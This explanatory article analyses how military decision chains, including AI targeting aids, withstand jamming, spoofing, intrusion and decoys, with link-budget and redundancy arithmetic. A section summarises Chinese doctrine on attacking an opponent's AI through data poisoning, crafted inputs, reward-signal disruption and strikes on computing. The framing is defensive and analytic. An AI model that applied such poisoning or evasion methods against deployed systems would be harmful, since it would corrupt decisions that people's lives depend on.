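# Protecting military communications and AI decision systems from jamming, intrusion and deception

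## Military decision systems and the attacks they face

A military decision system is the chain of sensors, radio links, software, AI models and people that turns observations into orders. Commanders use it to learn where the enemy is, choose a response and tell the troops in time. Armed forces call this work command and control, which *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), defines as a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces. The work is much older than computers, but sensors now produce more data than staff officers can read, so militaries have turned to AI models to sort images, match reports and suggest targets. According to Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*, the Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, described the US-Israeli campaign against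 Iran as the first with AI in the entire cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis to targeting and assessment.

An enemy can attack such a chain in several ways. It can jam the radio links with noise, break into the software, transmit counterfeit signals, or use decoys that need no electronics, such as inflatable tanks. A defense against one of these attacks often does nothing against another, so defenders need to know which part of the chain each attack affects.

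### From a sensor to an order

Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs three armored vehicles at the edge of a wood. The camera needs a clear view, and the drone needs its own position and the correct time, normally from satellite navigation. If the coordinates are wrong, artillery that relies on them will fire at the wrong place, even if the picture is sharp.

The drone's radio then has to deliver the report to a receiver several kilometers away. This requires a signal strong enough relative to the noise at the receiver, enough capacity for the file, and cryptographic keys at both ends. The photograph may be several megabytes, while a line of text giving the number of vehicles, the grid reference and the time fits into a hundred bytes. This difference matters a great deal once the link degrades.

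Software at the command post performs data fusion, combining reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where. If a ground radar has also detected three moving objects nearby, the software has to work out whether the drone and the radar observed the same three vehicles or six different ones. This requires compatible formats, and clocks and coordinates that agree. It also requires a sound assumption about how often two sensors go wrong together. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of real tanks in the wood are even before any report comes in, and that each sensor is nine times as likely to report tanks when they are there as when they are not. One report raises the odds to 9 to 1, and a second, independent report raises them to 81 to 1. If the same trick would fool both sensors, the second report adds almost nothing and the odds stay near 9 to 1, but software designed to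 treat the sensors as independent will still display 81 to 1. In a December 2025 article for The Forge, an Australian Department of Defence website, Shaza Arif warns that tampered data impairs this kind of fusion and recommends independent sensing channels of different types.

An AI model may next label the vehicles by type, rank them against other targets and propose a weapon. It needs inputs that resemble its training data, model files that nobody has altered, and either a capable computer on site or a link to one elsewhere. The commander needs the result while the vehicles are still at the wood, and a way to judge it, such as the picture itself, the age of the report or a second source. The order then goes to an artillery battery over a radio link, at least the second one used for this decision, and the battery needs proof that the order came from the commander.

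Much of the US military still runs the middle of this chain by hand. Data reaches an operations center on many separate displays, and analysts retype it into another system, partly because the sources differ in format and classification level. According to GAO, the Pentagon calls this the "swivel chair" approach and plans to replace it with integrated data under a concept called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). Early descriptions of CJADC2 had it connecting every sensor to every shooter, but a senior Air Force official told GAO that most people now regard that aim as unrealistic. Retyping is slow and invites mistakes, but it also means a person sees every report, and an integrated system loses that check unless its designers add one.

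### The four layers of NGC2

The US Army's version of an integrated system is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a program to replace its battlefield network and command software. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. It began with two competing software prototypes, one from Anduril at the 4th Infantry Division and one from Lockheed Martin at the 25th. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes four layers, and the drone's report would pass through them from the bottom up.

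The transport layer moves information between users. It includes high-frequency radios, radios that link aircraft with ground units, and jam-resistant satellite communications. Above it, the infrastructure layer supplies storage and computing. Some of this runs in the cloud, and some can run without it, which a unit needs when its long-distance link fails. The data layer holds a common source of information for every program on the network and shares it with the help of analytic and AI services, so fusion happens in this layer. At the top, the application layer gives the commander tools and a common operating picture, which is a shared map of information such as enemy positions and terrain, and the commander's order then travels back down through the same layers.

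The camera and the tree line are outside NGC2's four layers, so any error introduced before a report enters the transport layer arrives as ordinary, well-formed data.

### Where each attack lands

Jamming means transmitting noise or interference so that a receiver cannot recover the wanted signal. The jammer's crew need not understand the message, because jamming depends on how much of the jammer's power reaches the receiver compared with the power of the wanted signal. Jamming affects NGC2 in the transport layer, as well as radars and navigation receivers at the sensor end of the chain.

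Spoofing means transmitting a counterfeit signal that a receiver accepts as real. An enemy who imitates navigation satellites can shift a drone's computed position by a kilometer. The locations the drone reports are then off by the same distance, even though its camera and radio work perfectly.

In an intrusion, someone gains access to the computers themselves through a software flaw, a stolen password or a tampered component. Intrusions happen at the infrastructure, data and application layers, where an intruder can copy, delete or rewrite reports, or change the AI model.

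A decoy is a false object or emitter that sensors observe correctly but that misleads whoever interprets the observation. If the three vehicles at the wood are inflatable, the drone's photograph of them is still accurate.

Attacks on AI models are mostly variations on these. An evasion attack alters a trained model's input so that it gives a wrong answer. Painting a pattern on a real truck does this from outside, much as a decoy would, while altering the image file requires an intrusion. Poisoning corrupts the data that developers use to train a model or that the model retrieves in use. Arif, in The Forge, lists possible targets, including sensors, communication links and the places where an army stores and labels its data. The labeling may happen years before a battle and on another continent, so a commander in the field has little chance of inspecting it.

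Security engineers sort the resulting damage by type. A system loses availability when data or services do not reach the people who need them, as when the drone's report never arrives. It loses integrity when the data is wrong and people or programs rely on it. Staff usually notice lost availability because the map stops updating or the radio operator hears noise, and they can then try another link or send a runner. They may not notice lost integrity until shells fall on an empty wood. Lost integrity is therefore more treacherous, but it is not always worse. A battery that receives no order for twenty minutes during an assault can lose the battle even if all its data is correct. Attackers can also combine the two, as when they jam the ground radar to remove the one report that might have exposed the decoy.

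| Attack | Where it enters | Usual damage | Do encryption and authentication help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Radio, radar and navigation receivers | Availability | Only indirectly, by hiding which frequency comes next |
| Spoofing | The same receivers | Integrity | Yes, if the receiver can verify the signal's origin |
| Intrusion | Infrastructure, data and application layers | Either, plus loss of secrecy | In part, until the intruder holds the keys |
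| Decoy | In front of the sensor | Integrity | No |

The last column follows from what cryptography does. Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key so that outsiders cannot read it. Authentication adds a short tag, which the sender computes from the message and a key. The receiver repeats the computation and discards the message if the tags differ. With a 128-bit tag, a forger without the key has one chance in 2^128 per guess. Authentication therefore blocks forged orders and reports altered in transit, and a counter or time stamp inside the message lets the receiver reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again. But jamming blocks an encrypted message as easily as a plain one, and an intruder on a computer that holds the unencrypted data doesn't need to break the encryption.

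Cryptography cannot detect a decoy. If an Army drone with valid keys photographs a fake tank and encrypts the image, the command post receives exactly what the drone sent. Authentication establishes who sent a message and that nobody changed it in transit, but not whether the object in the picture is a tank. Zero trust, a security strategy that GAO describes as verifying anything and anyone attempting to gain access to a network, has the same limit. The drone passes the check because it does belong to the Army, even though its picture is misleading.

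### Chinese writing on attacking an opponent's AI

Armies have jammed radios and built dummy tanks for generations. The evidence that an opponent would target the AI in a decision system itself comes largely from publications by and about China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024) describes a developing PLA concept, "multidomain precision warfare", which rests on an idea about networks generally. It holds that the networking that gives US forces their power also makes them depend on one another, so an attacker can target those dependencies instead of fighting ship against ship and tank against tank.

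PLA authors then worked out what AI adds. A PLA Daily essay of February 11, 2020 contrasted warfare with humans in the loop with a future kind with "data in the loop", where the two sides compete first for control of data. It called for Chinese advantages in data, computing power and algorithms. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a 2021 analysis by the US research organization CNA, found the same three stressed across Chinese writing on the subject. Counter-AI doctrine treats them as targets to attack.

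In May 2025, PLA Daily set out a doctrine for attacking the data, algorithms and computing power behind military AI, probably in the article by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie that Morris, Gao and Wei (2025) cite from that month in *PLA Watch #5*. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, from November 2025, gives the fuller account in English. Attacks on data inject junk and corrupted examples, or use coatings and emitters to change a vehicle's radar, heat and visual signature, and even imitate another vehicle's engine vibration. Attacks on algorithms use crafted inputs and logic tricks to exploit a model's weak points and send it on fruitless searches. Attacks on computing power include missile and cyber strikes on data centers and links, as well as floods of electromagnetic noise meant to tie up scarce processing capacity. PLA Daily described hitting all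 three at once as the most reliable way to "break intelligence". One possible reason is that an army can use whatever survives to repair the rest, retraining a damaged model with clean data or cross-checking suspect data with spare computing power.

This is fairly strong evidence of intent, because it recurs over several years in the military's own newspaper, but it is thin evidence that the methods work, and thinner for some of them than for others. Chinese firms sell equipment for the data side. Defense One mentions inflatable, full-scale decoys of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors. A catalog shows that a product exists, but not how it affects a particular American recognition model. The PLA has also drilled with decoys, at its Zhurihe training ground and elsewhere, but its own forces were on both sides of those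 drills.

The proposals about algorithms have less evidence behind them. Defense One's account includes the idea of confusing an AI by breaking its "reward" signal, which makes sense against a model still in training. A recognition model in the field typically runs with fixed parameters and receives no reward, and it is hard to see how an enemy would reach one that did. Noise breaks communications links. It might also exhaust a command post's processors, depending on how the software filters its inputs, but Defense One cites no trial of that.

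PLA authors know that China's own systems share this weakness. A PLA Daily essay of May 7, 2020, conceded that AI algorithms built on big data remain vulnerable to poisoned data, and treated breaking into an enemy's systems as normal in war. Analysts writing in Breaking Defense (2021) reported that PLA officers had called data integrity "the Achilles' heel" of the US plan for joint command. The same analysts examined 350 unclassified Chinese military contracts and found none that focused on resilient networks or secure datasets, though that count is old and leaves out secret work. Chinese companies now sell software that tests models against manipulated inputs, and a People's Daily article of January 2026, in an English summary by Chinascope, recommends frequency hopping and redundant links to counter AI-driven electronic warfare. Still, Morris and colleagues found PLA authors in 2025 complaining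 of incompatible systems, isolated data stores and officers who rely too heavily on automation. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) maintains that integration is the key to the PLA's AI goals. If so, progress toward those goals will give China more of the dependencies it hopes to exploit in others.

American concern has also grown. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco (2026) argues that relying on AI to analyze large datasets makes data corruption a possible military strategy. US officials quoted by Tucker (2026) in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* expect AI to make an already murky information environment worse.

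### What resilience means

Resilience is the ability to keep doing the essential task under attack and to recover afterwards, while prevention aims to keep attacks from succeeding at all. Both are worth paying for, but prevention alone works poorly against an enemy who keeps trying. If a defense stops 99 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. The chance is higher if the enemy learns from each failure. The designer of a resilient system therefore assumes that some attacks will succeed and asks how much of the task can still be done when they do.

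The word means little without a specified task, attack, minimum acceptable performance and time allowed for recovery. For the drone and its battery, a requirement that testers could check might be that a hundred-byte target report reaches the guns within one minute despite a jammer of a given power at a given distance. Live video may stop during the jamming but must return within ten minutes after it ends.

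Official usage is often looser. Army testers evaluating an NGC2 test in January and February 2026 judged the transport capabilities "resilient and effective", "while not stressed to the fullest capacity", according to GAO. The links worked in this test, but how they would behave under a determined attack remains unknown. The testers left two tasks for later events, testing the exchange between the data layer and the cloud under simulated denied, degraded, intermittent and limited communications, and reviewing the system's vulnerabilities.

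Military systems must cope with false messages as well as keep messages flowing. Using three radio links instead of one makes a true report more likely to get through a jammed area, but it does the same for a false one. To recover from false data, a person or a system has to notice the error, remove the bad report and everything the software derived from it, and carry on with less information. A human reviewer can do some of this. Arif, writing in The Forge, counts human review among the main remedies but concedes that it can reduce the benefit of a fast decision aid, which helps commanders only if they can act at its speed.

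## Keeping a radio link working under jamming

A radio engineer can calculate whether a link could deliver a hundred-byte target report despite a jammer of known power at a known distance. The engineer compares the power reaching the receiver from the jammer and from the friendly transmitter, then works out how much stronger the jamming can be than the signal before the link fails. An army determines much of the result in advance by choosing its antennas, its bandwidth and, above all, how much data it tries to send.

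### How strong the jammer is at the receiver

Engineers express such comparisons in decibels (dB). A power ratio R equals 10 × log10(R) dB, so 10 dB means ten times the power, 20 dB a hundred times and 30 dB a thousand times. Doubling the power adds about 3 dB, and −20 dB means one hundredth of the power. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their decibel values, so an engineer can draw up a link budget by listing every gain and loss between two antennas and adding them up.

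In free space, radio waves spread over an ever larger sphere, and the power that a receiving antenna collects falls with the square of the distance. Antennas also concentrate power in some directions. An antenna's gain is the factor by which it does so, compared with one that radiates equally all around. Let the friendly transmitter have power Pt, antenna gain Gt and distance dt from the receiver, and let the jammer have Pj, Gj and dj. The receiver's own antenna has gain Rt toward the transmitter and Rj toward the jammer. If both use the same frequency, everything else cancels, and the jammer-to-signal ratio at the receiver is

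J/S = (Pj × Gj × Rj × dt²) / (Pt × Gt × Rt × dj²)

Suppose a receiver is 10 km from a 10 W transmitter and 50 km from a 1 kW jammer, and all the antenna gains are equal. The jammer has 100 times the transmitter's power (+20 dB), but it is five times as far away, which weakens its signal 25-fold (−14 dB). At the receiver, the jammer's signal is therefore about 6 dB stronger than the transmitter's, a factor of four.

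Real terrain changes this figure considerably. Between antennas close to flat ground, received power falls with roughly the fourth power of distance, because the reflection off the ground partly cancels the direct wave. If that held for both paths, the same jammer's signal would arrive 8 dB weaker than the friendly signal. But an enemy can put the jammer on an aircraft, where it has a clear line of sight to the receiver, while the friendly signal still travels close to the ground.

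### Why short messages outlast video

A receiver can recover a signal that is weaker than the jamming if the transmitter sends data much more slowly than the bandwidth would allow. Each bit then lasts long enough for the receiver to add up many samples of it. The signal's contributions reinforce one another while the jamming's mostly cancel. Engineers call the benefit processing gain and calculate it as bandwidth divided by data rate. The jamming margin follows from it:

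jamming margin = processing gain − required signal-to-noise ratio − losses

The required ratio is what the receiver needs, after summing, to read the bits with few errors. In this example, that ratio is 10 dB, imperfect equipment loses another 2 dB, and the signal is spread over 10 MHz. The processing gain is then 1,000 (30 dB) at 10 kbit/s, but only 10 (10 dB) at 1 Mbit/s.

| Link | Processing gain | Jamming margin | Jammer-to-signal ratio | Result |
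|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kbit/s | 30 dB | 18 dB | 6 dB | Works, 12 dB to spare |
| 1 Mbit/s | 10 dB | −2 dB | 6 dB | Fails by 8 dB |
| 1 Mbit/s, antenna 20 dB less sensitive toward the jammer | 10 dB | −2 dB | −14 dB | Works, 12 dB to spare |

Video and large data flows therefore fail before short messages do. A jammer would have to come within about 13 km of the receiver to break the 10 kbit/s link, but it can break the 1 Mbit/s link from up to about 126 km away if nothing blocks its signal. At 10 kbit/s, a hundred-byte report takes 0.08 seconds to send, while a three-megabyte photograph takes 40 minutes. Software on the drone that turns the picture into a line of text would get the report through, but the commander could not then check the report against the picture.

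The radio has to lower its data rate for any of this to help, and ordinary equipment may not do so in time. Hoffmann, Kulacz and colleagues (2026), in *Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks*, ran a 5G link through a channel emulator that added pulsed noise in place of a jammer. The standard controller kept the data rate near its maximum for most of the attack, and 37.84 percent of data blocks needed at least one retransmission. A simple rule without machine learning, which switched the link to a slow, robust setting whenever errors rose, cut that share to 5.99 percent. *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies* (2025) reports that with a similar rule, also without machine learning, 95 percent of test packets made the round trip within about 56 milliseconds under jamming.

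### Spreading and hopping

Direct-sequence spreading achieves processing gain by multiplying each data bit by a much faster sequence of plus and minus ones, called chips, which both radios generate from a shared key. At 10 kbit/s over 10 MHz, about a thousand chips carry each bit. The receiver aligns its copy of the sequence with the incoming signal and multiplies again. This undoes the transmitter's sign changes, so the thousand chips add up to one strong bit. The jamming did not go through the first multiplication, so the second one spreads it across the full 10 MHz, and a narrow filter then removes all but about a thousandth of it.

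A jammer that exceeds the margin can still block the link, and one strong enough to overload the receiver's amplifier can block it before reaching the margin. The receiver also gets no benefit from spreading until it has found the timing of the sequence, so a radio is vulnerable while joining a network. The sequence must also be secret. LoRa, a commercial standard for low-power sensors, spreads its signal in a publicly known pattern. *Impact of Reactive Jamming Attacks on LoRaWAN* (2025) describes a hardware jammer that detects a LoRa frame and then transmits random symbols in the same format. Spreading gives little protection against such a jammer, because the receiver's processing reinforces the false symbols just as it does the real ones.

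In frequency hopping, both radios jump from channel to channel in an order they derive from a key. Dividing 10 MHz into 1,000 channels of 10 kHz gives the same 30 dB as before if the enemy jams all the channels equally. The enemy can do more damage by jamming fewer channels harder. In the worked example, the jammer has enough power to ruin about 63 channels at once, so it spoils about 6 percent of the hops. *Ultra-CAN* (2026), a simulation study of a drone radio, gives hopping's benefit over a signal that stays on the jammed frequency as −10 × log10(f), where f is the jammed fraction of the band. Across 192 simulated conditions, the predicted error rates were off by at most 1.3 percent.

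An enemy can also try to follow the hops by detecting each new channel and jamming it before the radio moves on, but the jamming signal arrives late because it takes a longer path. If the two radios are 10 km apart and the jammer is 50 km from each, the path through the jammer is 100 km long, 90 km longer than the direct one. The jamming then arrives 300 microseconds late, even if the jammer's electronics respond instantly. By that time, a radio that makes more than about 3,300 hops a second has already left the channel. A slower radio, or one with the jammer close by, loses this protection.

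### Repairing what the jammer destroys

Hopping leaves gaps in the message wherever a hop lands on a jammed channel, and error-correcting codes fill them. The transmitter adds redundant bits, for example turning 8 data bits into a 16-bit codeword, so that the receiver can work out the original from a damaged copy. These codes can repair a few scattered errors per codeword, but a jammed hop damages many consecutive bits. The transmitter therefore interleaves the codewords, sending the first bit of each of 16 codewords in one hop, the second bit of each in the next, and so on. Losing one hop then removes a single bit from each codeword, which the code can repair, instead of wiping out a whole codeword.

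This code halves the data rate and adds a delay, since the receiver has to collect all 16 hops before it can decode anything. Once too many hops are bad, a code stops helping and can even do harm. Ge and Roberts (2026), in *RemoteRF*, transmitted interleaved codewords of this size over the air at 915 MHz while a nearby radio sent bursts of interference. Under strong bursts, the standard decoder did worse than no code at all, because it gave more weight to the strong but corrupted symbols than to the weaker clean ones in the same codeword. A receiver that detects jammed symbols can avoid this by treating them as missing.

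Even when a radio link avoids most jamming, the few remaining bit errors make long packets more likely to be lost than short ones. Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026), in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, simulated a frequency-hopping drone link and calculated a loss rate of 1.3 percent for packets of 1,000 bits and 19 percent for packets of 100,000 bits. A code that corrected one error per packet reduced the loss rate for the short packets to 0.08 percent. For the long packets, a code that corrected ten errors still left a loss rate of 4.7 percent.

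### Antennas and optical links

Unlike the methods described so far, a directional antenna reduces the jamming power that the radio receives. If the antenna's gain is 10 dB higher toward the friendly transmitter than toward the jammer, the jammer-to-signal ratio falls by 10 dB. The crew has to point the antenna, and if the jammer lies in the same direction as the friendly transmitter, the antenna strengthens both signals.

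A null-steering antenna cancels a jammer's signal by combining the outputs of several elements. The jammer's wave reaches each element at a slightly different moment. A processor shifts and scales the output of one element until its jamming is equal and opposite to the jamming in another, then adds the two. This removes the jamming but not a signal from another direction, which reaches the elements with different delays. An antenna with N elements can cancel at most N − 1 independent jammers this way, so an enemy can defeat it by using more.

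The 20 dB null in the worked example is modest by laboratory standards. *Jamming-Resistant UAV Communications* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-antenna receiver that decoded the signal even when the jammer was 40 dB stronger. Its filter searches for the combination of antenna outputs that best reproduces a known preamble, a fixed sequence that the transmitter sends periodically. It doesn't need to know in advance where the transmitter or jammer is, and it uses ordinary signal processing with no trained model. But the jammer in the hardware test was a single pure tone. Wideband noise is harder to cancel because the two outputs have to match at every frequency. Reflections off buildings add to the difficulty by bringing the jamming in from several directions at once.

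Some receivers measure the jammer during a short period when no friendly radio transmits. A jammer that stays silent until the data transmission begins leaves them with nothing to measure. *Joint Jammer Mitigation and Data Detection* (2025) proposes estimating the jamming and the data together, without such a period, and evaluates the idea in simulations of a 32-antenna base station.

Optical links avoid radio. A laser carries the data, a telescope at the far end collects the light, and a filter blocks other colors. A beam that widens by a tenth of a milliradian is only a meter across after 10 km. An enemy has to shine light into the telescope's narrow field of view to jam the link, and has to get into or very near the beam to intercept it. But fog, cloud, smoke and hills block the beam, and two moving vehicles have trouble keeping it on target. A drone can instead unspool optical fiber behind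 it, which solves the weather and pointing problems but limits the drone's range to the length of the fiber.

### Hiding the transmission

A link that survives jamming can still get its crew killed, because an enemy who detects a transmission can take bearings on it from two places and shell the spot where they cross. Detection also lets the enemy aim a jammer at the transmission. In Military Embedded Systems' *Resilient tactical communications for air and missile defense in contested environments* (2026), an executive of the radio maker Cubic Defense lists the detection and targeting of emitters among the main dangers of electronic warfare. Encryption does not prevent detection, and transmitting at higher power makes it easier. Raising the power from 10 W to 100 W gains 10 dB against the jammer, but in free space it also roughly triples the distance at which the enemy can detect the radio.

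In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved the square-root law, which limits how much a radio can send without being noticed. In n uses of a noisy channel, a sender can reliably transmit only on the order of √n bits if an eavesdropper is to do little better than guess whether anyone is transmitting. An eavesdropper who averages the received power over n samples sees random variation that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the sender's power has to shrink at the same rate to stay within that variation. At such low power, the number of bits per sample is proportional to the power, so the total grows as n × 1/√n, or √n. Transmitting for 100 times as long therefore delivers only ten times as much data.

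Bash and colleagues' proof also gives a usable limit on signal strength. An eavesdropper who guesses has a false-alarm probability and a missed-detection probability that add up to 1. To keep the sum above 1 − ε, it is enough to keep the eavesdropper's signal-to-noise ratio below 2√2 × ε/√n. With ε = 0.1 and 10 MHz of bandwidth, one second contains 20 million samples, and the signal has to stay about 42 dB below the noise. If the friendly receiver gets the signal no better than the eavesdropper, an ideal code can carry about 900 bits in that second, roughly one hundred-byte target report. The three-megabyte photograph would take about 22 years, because a longer transmission has to use a weaker signal.

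Distance relaxes the limit. In free space, an enemy five times as far away as the friendly receiver gets a signal 25 times weaker, which allows 25 times the power and 25 times the bits. Spreading the signal over a wider band does not remove the limit, because, as Bash and colleagues point out, the number of hidden bits grows only with the square root of the bandwidth. A secret code does not remove it either, because the eavesdropper in their proof uses a plain power detector, which works without any knowledge of the code.

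Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, derived exact constants for the law and extended it to other channels. Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024), in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, bounded the constant for noise that does not follow a bell curve. The law assumes that the eavesdropper knows the background noise precisely. A friendly jammer can undermine this assumption by continually changing the noise, and *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) cites a proof that such help allows a steady hidden data rate. Real battlefields have a lot of uncertain noise, so the figure of 900 bits is cautious. The figure also assumes that the two radios already share a secret.

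A crew that moves its radio off a jammed channel may also want to hide the switch, because a jammer that monitors the band can notice the drop in energy there and follow. In *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers*, Hazra and Harshan (2026) have the victim share a helper's frequency while the two adjust their power so that the energy on both channels looks unchanged. In their test on software-defined radios, classifiers trained on recorded energy levels mostly failed to detect the switch.

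### Radios that learn to resist jamming

Machine learning could let radios adapt to jammers that nobody has described in advance. *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, December 2025) reported that some such tools had reached testing and evaluation but none was in full operational use. Much of the research evidence comes from simulation because, as *The S-ICDF Dataset* (2026) notes, intentional jamming is illegal, so real examples are hard to collect.

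Some systems learn which channel to use next. Grekhov and colleagues, at the Kyiv Aviation Institute, trained a small neural network to hop among 16 channels against a simulated jammer that learned from its past moves. The trained network used all the channels almost equally and avoided the jammer on about 96 to 97 percent of hops. Random choice would have avoided it on 15 out of 16, or 94 percent, so training mostly reproduced what a key-driven hopping radio already does. They argue that even cryptographic hopping sequences are vulnerable to a jammer that learns, which is hard to accept because a sound cryptographic sequence has no pattern of transitions to learn. They also conclude that predictability matters more than jamming power, but they count a hop as successful whenever the jammer picks another channel, so power has no direct effect on their success rate.

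Adaptation can even make a radio easier to predict. *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* (2026), also a simulation, tested a radio that learned how to choose its channels against a jammer that could cover one channel in twelve. Jamming at random hit 8.3 percent of transmissions. A jammer with inside knowledge of the radio's method hit 13.5 percent. A more cautious hopping mode reduced that to 10.8 percent but carried slightly less data. Purely random hopping would have held both jammers to 8.3 percent.

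Learned receivers, which try to remove interference after it arrives, add more to the older methods. In *Clearing the Underbrush* (2026), Jain, Trepagnier and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory trained models to recover digital voice from beneath a television signal. Every model beat the traditional filters, and by some measures of audio quality the best one worked with interference about four times as strong as the voice. That model was too slow for live speech on a portable processor, where it took around five seconds and fell steadily behind. A smaller model kept up, with a delay of 92 milliseconds. The team mixed the signals on a computer rather than transmitting them together. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) describes an earlier US Air Force competition that used interference recorded partly over the air. Learned methods outperformed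 classical filters there too.

Television signals have a rich, regular structure for a model to learn, while random noise from a jammer has much less. Jain and colleagues have not yet tested their models on types of interference absent from the training data. Training on jammed examples helps when the jamming resembles them. In simulation, *Ultra-CAN* reduced the share of wrong bits from 35.6 to 2.1 percent against a steady tone slightly weaker than the signal, and from 44.5 to 8.1 percent against slightly stronger jamming of part of the band. With no jammer present, retraining the receiver raised the share of wrong bits from 0.48 to 0.77 percent.

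Simulation can predict some effects of jamming fairly well. When a jammer attacked a Wi-Fi link in *Design and Evaluation of Next-Generation Cellular Networks* (2026), the signal-to-interference ratio fell by about 65 percent both over the air and in a digital copy of the setup. Simulation is less reliable for predicting how well a trained receiver will perform. In the 915 MHz experiment by Ge and Roberts, a receiver trained only in simulation learned to ignore the affected symbols and stopped improving when there were too many of them. After further training on a few seconds of real recordings, it could suppress the interference and recover the bits even during strong bursts. A military radio would have to make such recordings while under attack, and an enemy who kept changing the jamming signal could make them obsolete.

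## Keeping a network working when links fail

An enemy can exceed any radio's jamming margin by bringing a strong enough jammer close enough, and hills, flat batteries and shellfire break links too. Armies therefore give a unit several ways to send the same message. US Army doctrine calls for four, ranked as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency (PACE), according to Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026). If the first channel fails, the crew tries the second, and so on. One possible plan, with typical figures, looks like this:

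| Rank | Channel | Signal delay | Capacity | What can stop this channel alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Commercial satellites in low orbit | From about 4 milliseconds | Tens of Mbit/s | The operator's software or policy |
| Alternate | Mesh radios | Milliseconds per relay | Up to a few Mbit/s | A nearby jammer, or too few radios in range |
| Contingency | Military satellite in geostationary orbit | About 240 milliseconds | Kilobits to a few Mbit/s | A jammer aimed at the satellite |
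| Emergency | High-frequency radio | Milliseconds | Up to about 10 kbit/s | A solar flare |

Software can switch channels automatically. For example, a router can send a short test message every second and change channels after three go unanswered. But because weak jamming can destroy long messages while short ones like these get through, the router also has to measure how much real data arrives. People also misjudge weak jamming. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* reports that soldiers at the Ivy Mass exercise in May 2026 mistook partial jamming for a fault in their own equipment and left their counter-jamming gear unused.

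### Mesh radios, two orbits and the ionosphere

A mesh network has no base station. Each radio regularly broadcasts a short message, records which neighbors it receives messages from and passes that list on, so every radio can work out a route to any other. When a neighbor's messages stop, the radios drop that link and compute a new route, usually within seconds. GAO lists vehicle-mounted and soldier-carried mesh radios among the hardware planned for NGC2.

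Relaying reduces the data rate because radios that share a frequency and can hear one another must take turns. A route of three hops carries about a third as much data as a single hop, and it works only when all three hops do. If each hop works 90 percent of the time and hops fail independently, the route works 0.9³, or 73 percent, of the time. Adding a second three-hop route with no relay in common raises the chance that at least one works to 93 percent. An enemy can also take bearings on the greetings radios send to find their neighbors.

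Satellites can relay signals over hills that block ground radio links. A geostationary satellite, 35,800 km above the equator, appears fixed in the sky, so a crew can point a dish at it once and leave it, and an enemy can do the same with a jammer. Satellites at about 550 km cross the sky in minutes, so continuous service needs hundreds of them, plus antennas that can track them. Because they are 65 times closer, their signal arrives about 36 dB stronger with the same transmitter and antennas.

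High-frequency radio, between 3 and 30 MHz, needs no satellites or relays. The ionosphere, a layer of charged particles in the upper atmosphere, bends the waves back to the ground hundreds or thousands of kilometers away. The usable frequencies change between day and night, so operators or software must keep choosing new ones. At 300 bit/s, a hundred-byte target report takes under three seconds to send, and a three-megabyte photograph takes 22 hours.

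### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose a unit has three paths and each fails 30 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, of the time. Now add a 10 percent chance of one event that disables all three, such as a shell hitting the truck that carries the radios. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The chance of losing everything becomes

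0.10 + 0.90 × 0.027 = 0.124, or about 12.4 percent

Adding a fourth path that is independent except for the shared event reduces the chance of losing every path only to 10.7 percent. More paths cannot bring it below 10 percent, because that is the chance of the shared event, which disables them all. Keeping three paths and halving the chance of that event, for instance by putting the radios on separate trucks, reduces the chance of losing every path to 7.6 percent. A planner with money for only one of these improvements would therefore do better to buy a second truck than a fourth radio.

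Testing paths one at a time does not reveal whether they share a cause of failure. If three paths each fail 30 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all three will be down together 2.7 percent of the time. A shared cause can raise that to 11 percent without changing the failure rate measured on any single path. To find shared causes, engineers have to list what each path depends on and look for repeats. Common ones are a generator, a router, a set of cryptographic keys that expire at the same time, or a clock that depends on satellite navigation.

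### Commercial satellites as a shared weakness

Ukraine's forces suffered a large common-cause failure on July 24, 2025. They relied on thousands of terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, partly because it had resisted Russian jamming. That evening the internal software that runs Starlink's core network failed, cutting off users around the world. According to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025), the commander of Ukraine's drone forces wrote at 10:41 p.m. that Starlink was down across the entire front. Service returned at about 1:05 a.m. During the outage, crews flew combat missions without video, and one drone commander said his unit had to postpone several operations.

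Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by the time of the outage, but spares were no help because all the terminals depended on the same software. An outage of two and a half hours is about 0.03 percent of a year, so a service with one such failure a year is still available 99.97 percent of the time. That figure would look excellent in a contract, but a unit attacking during the outage has no link.

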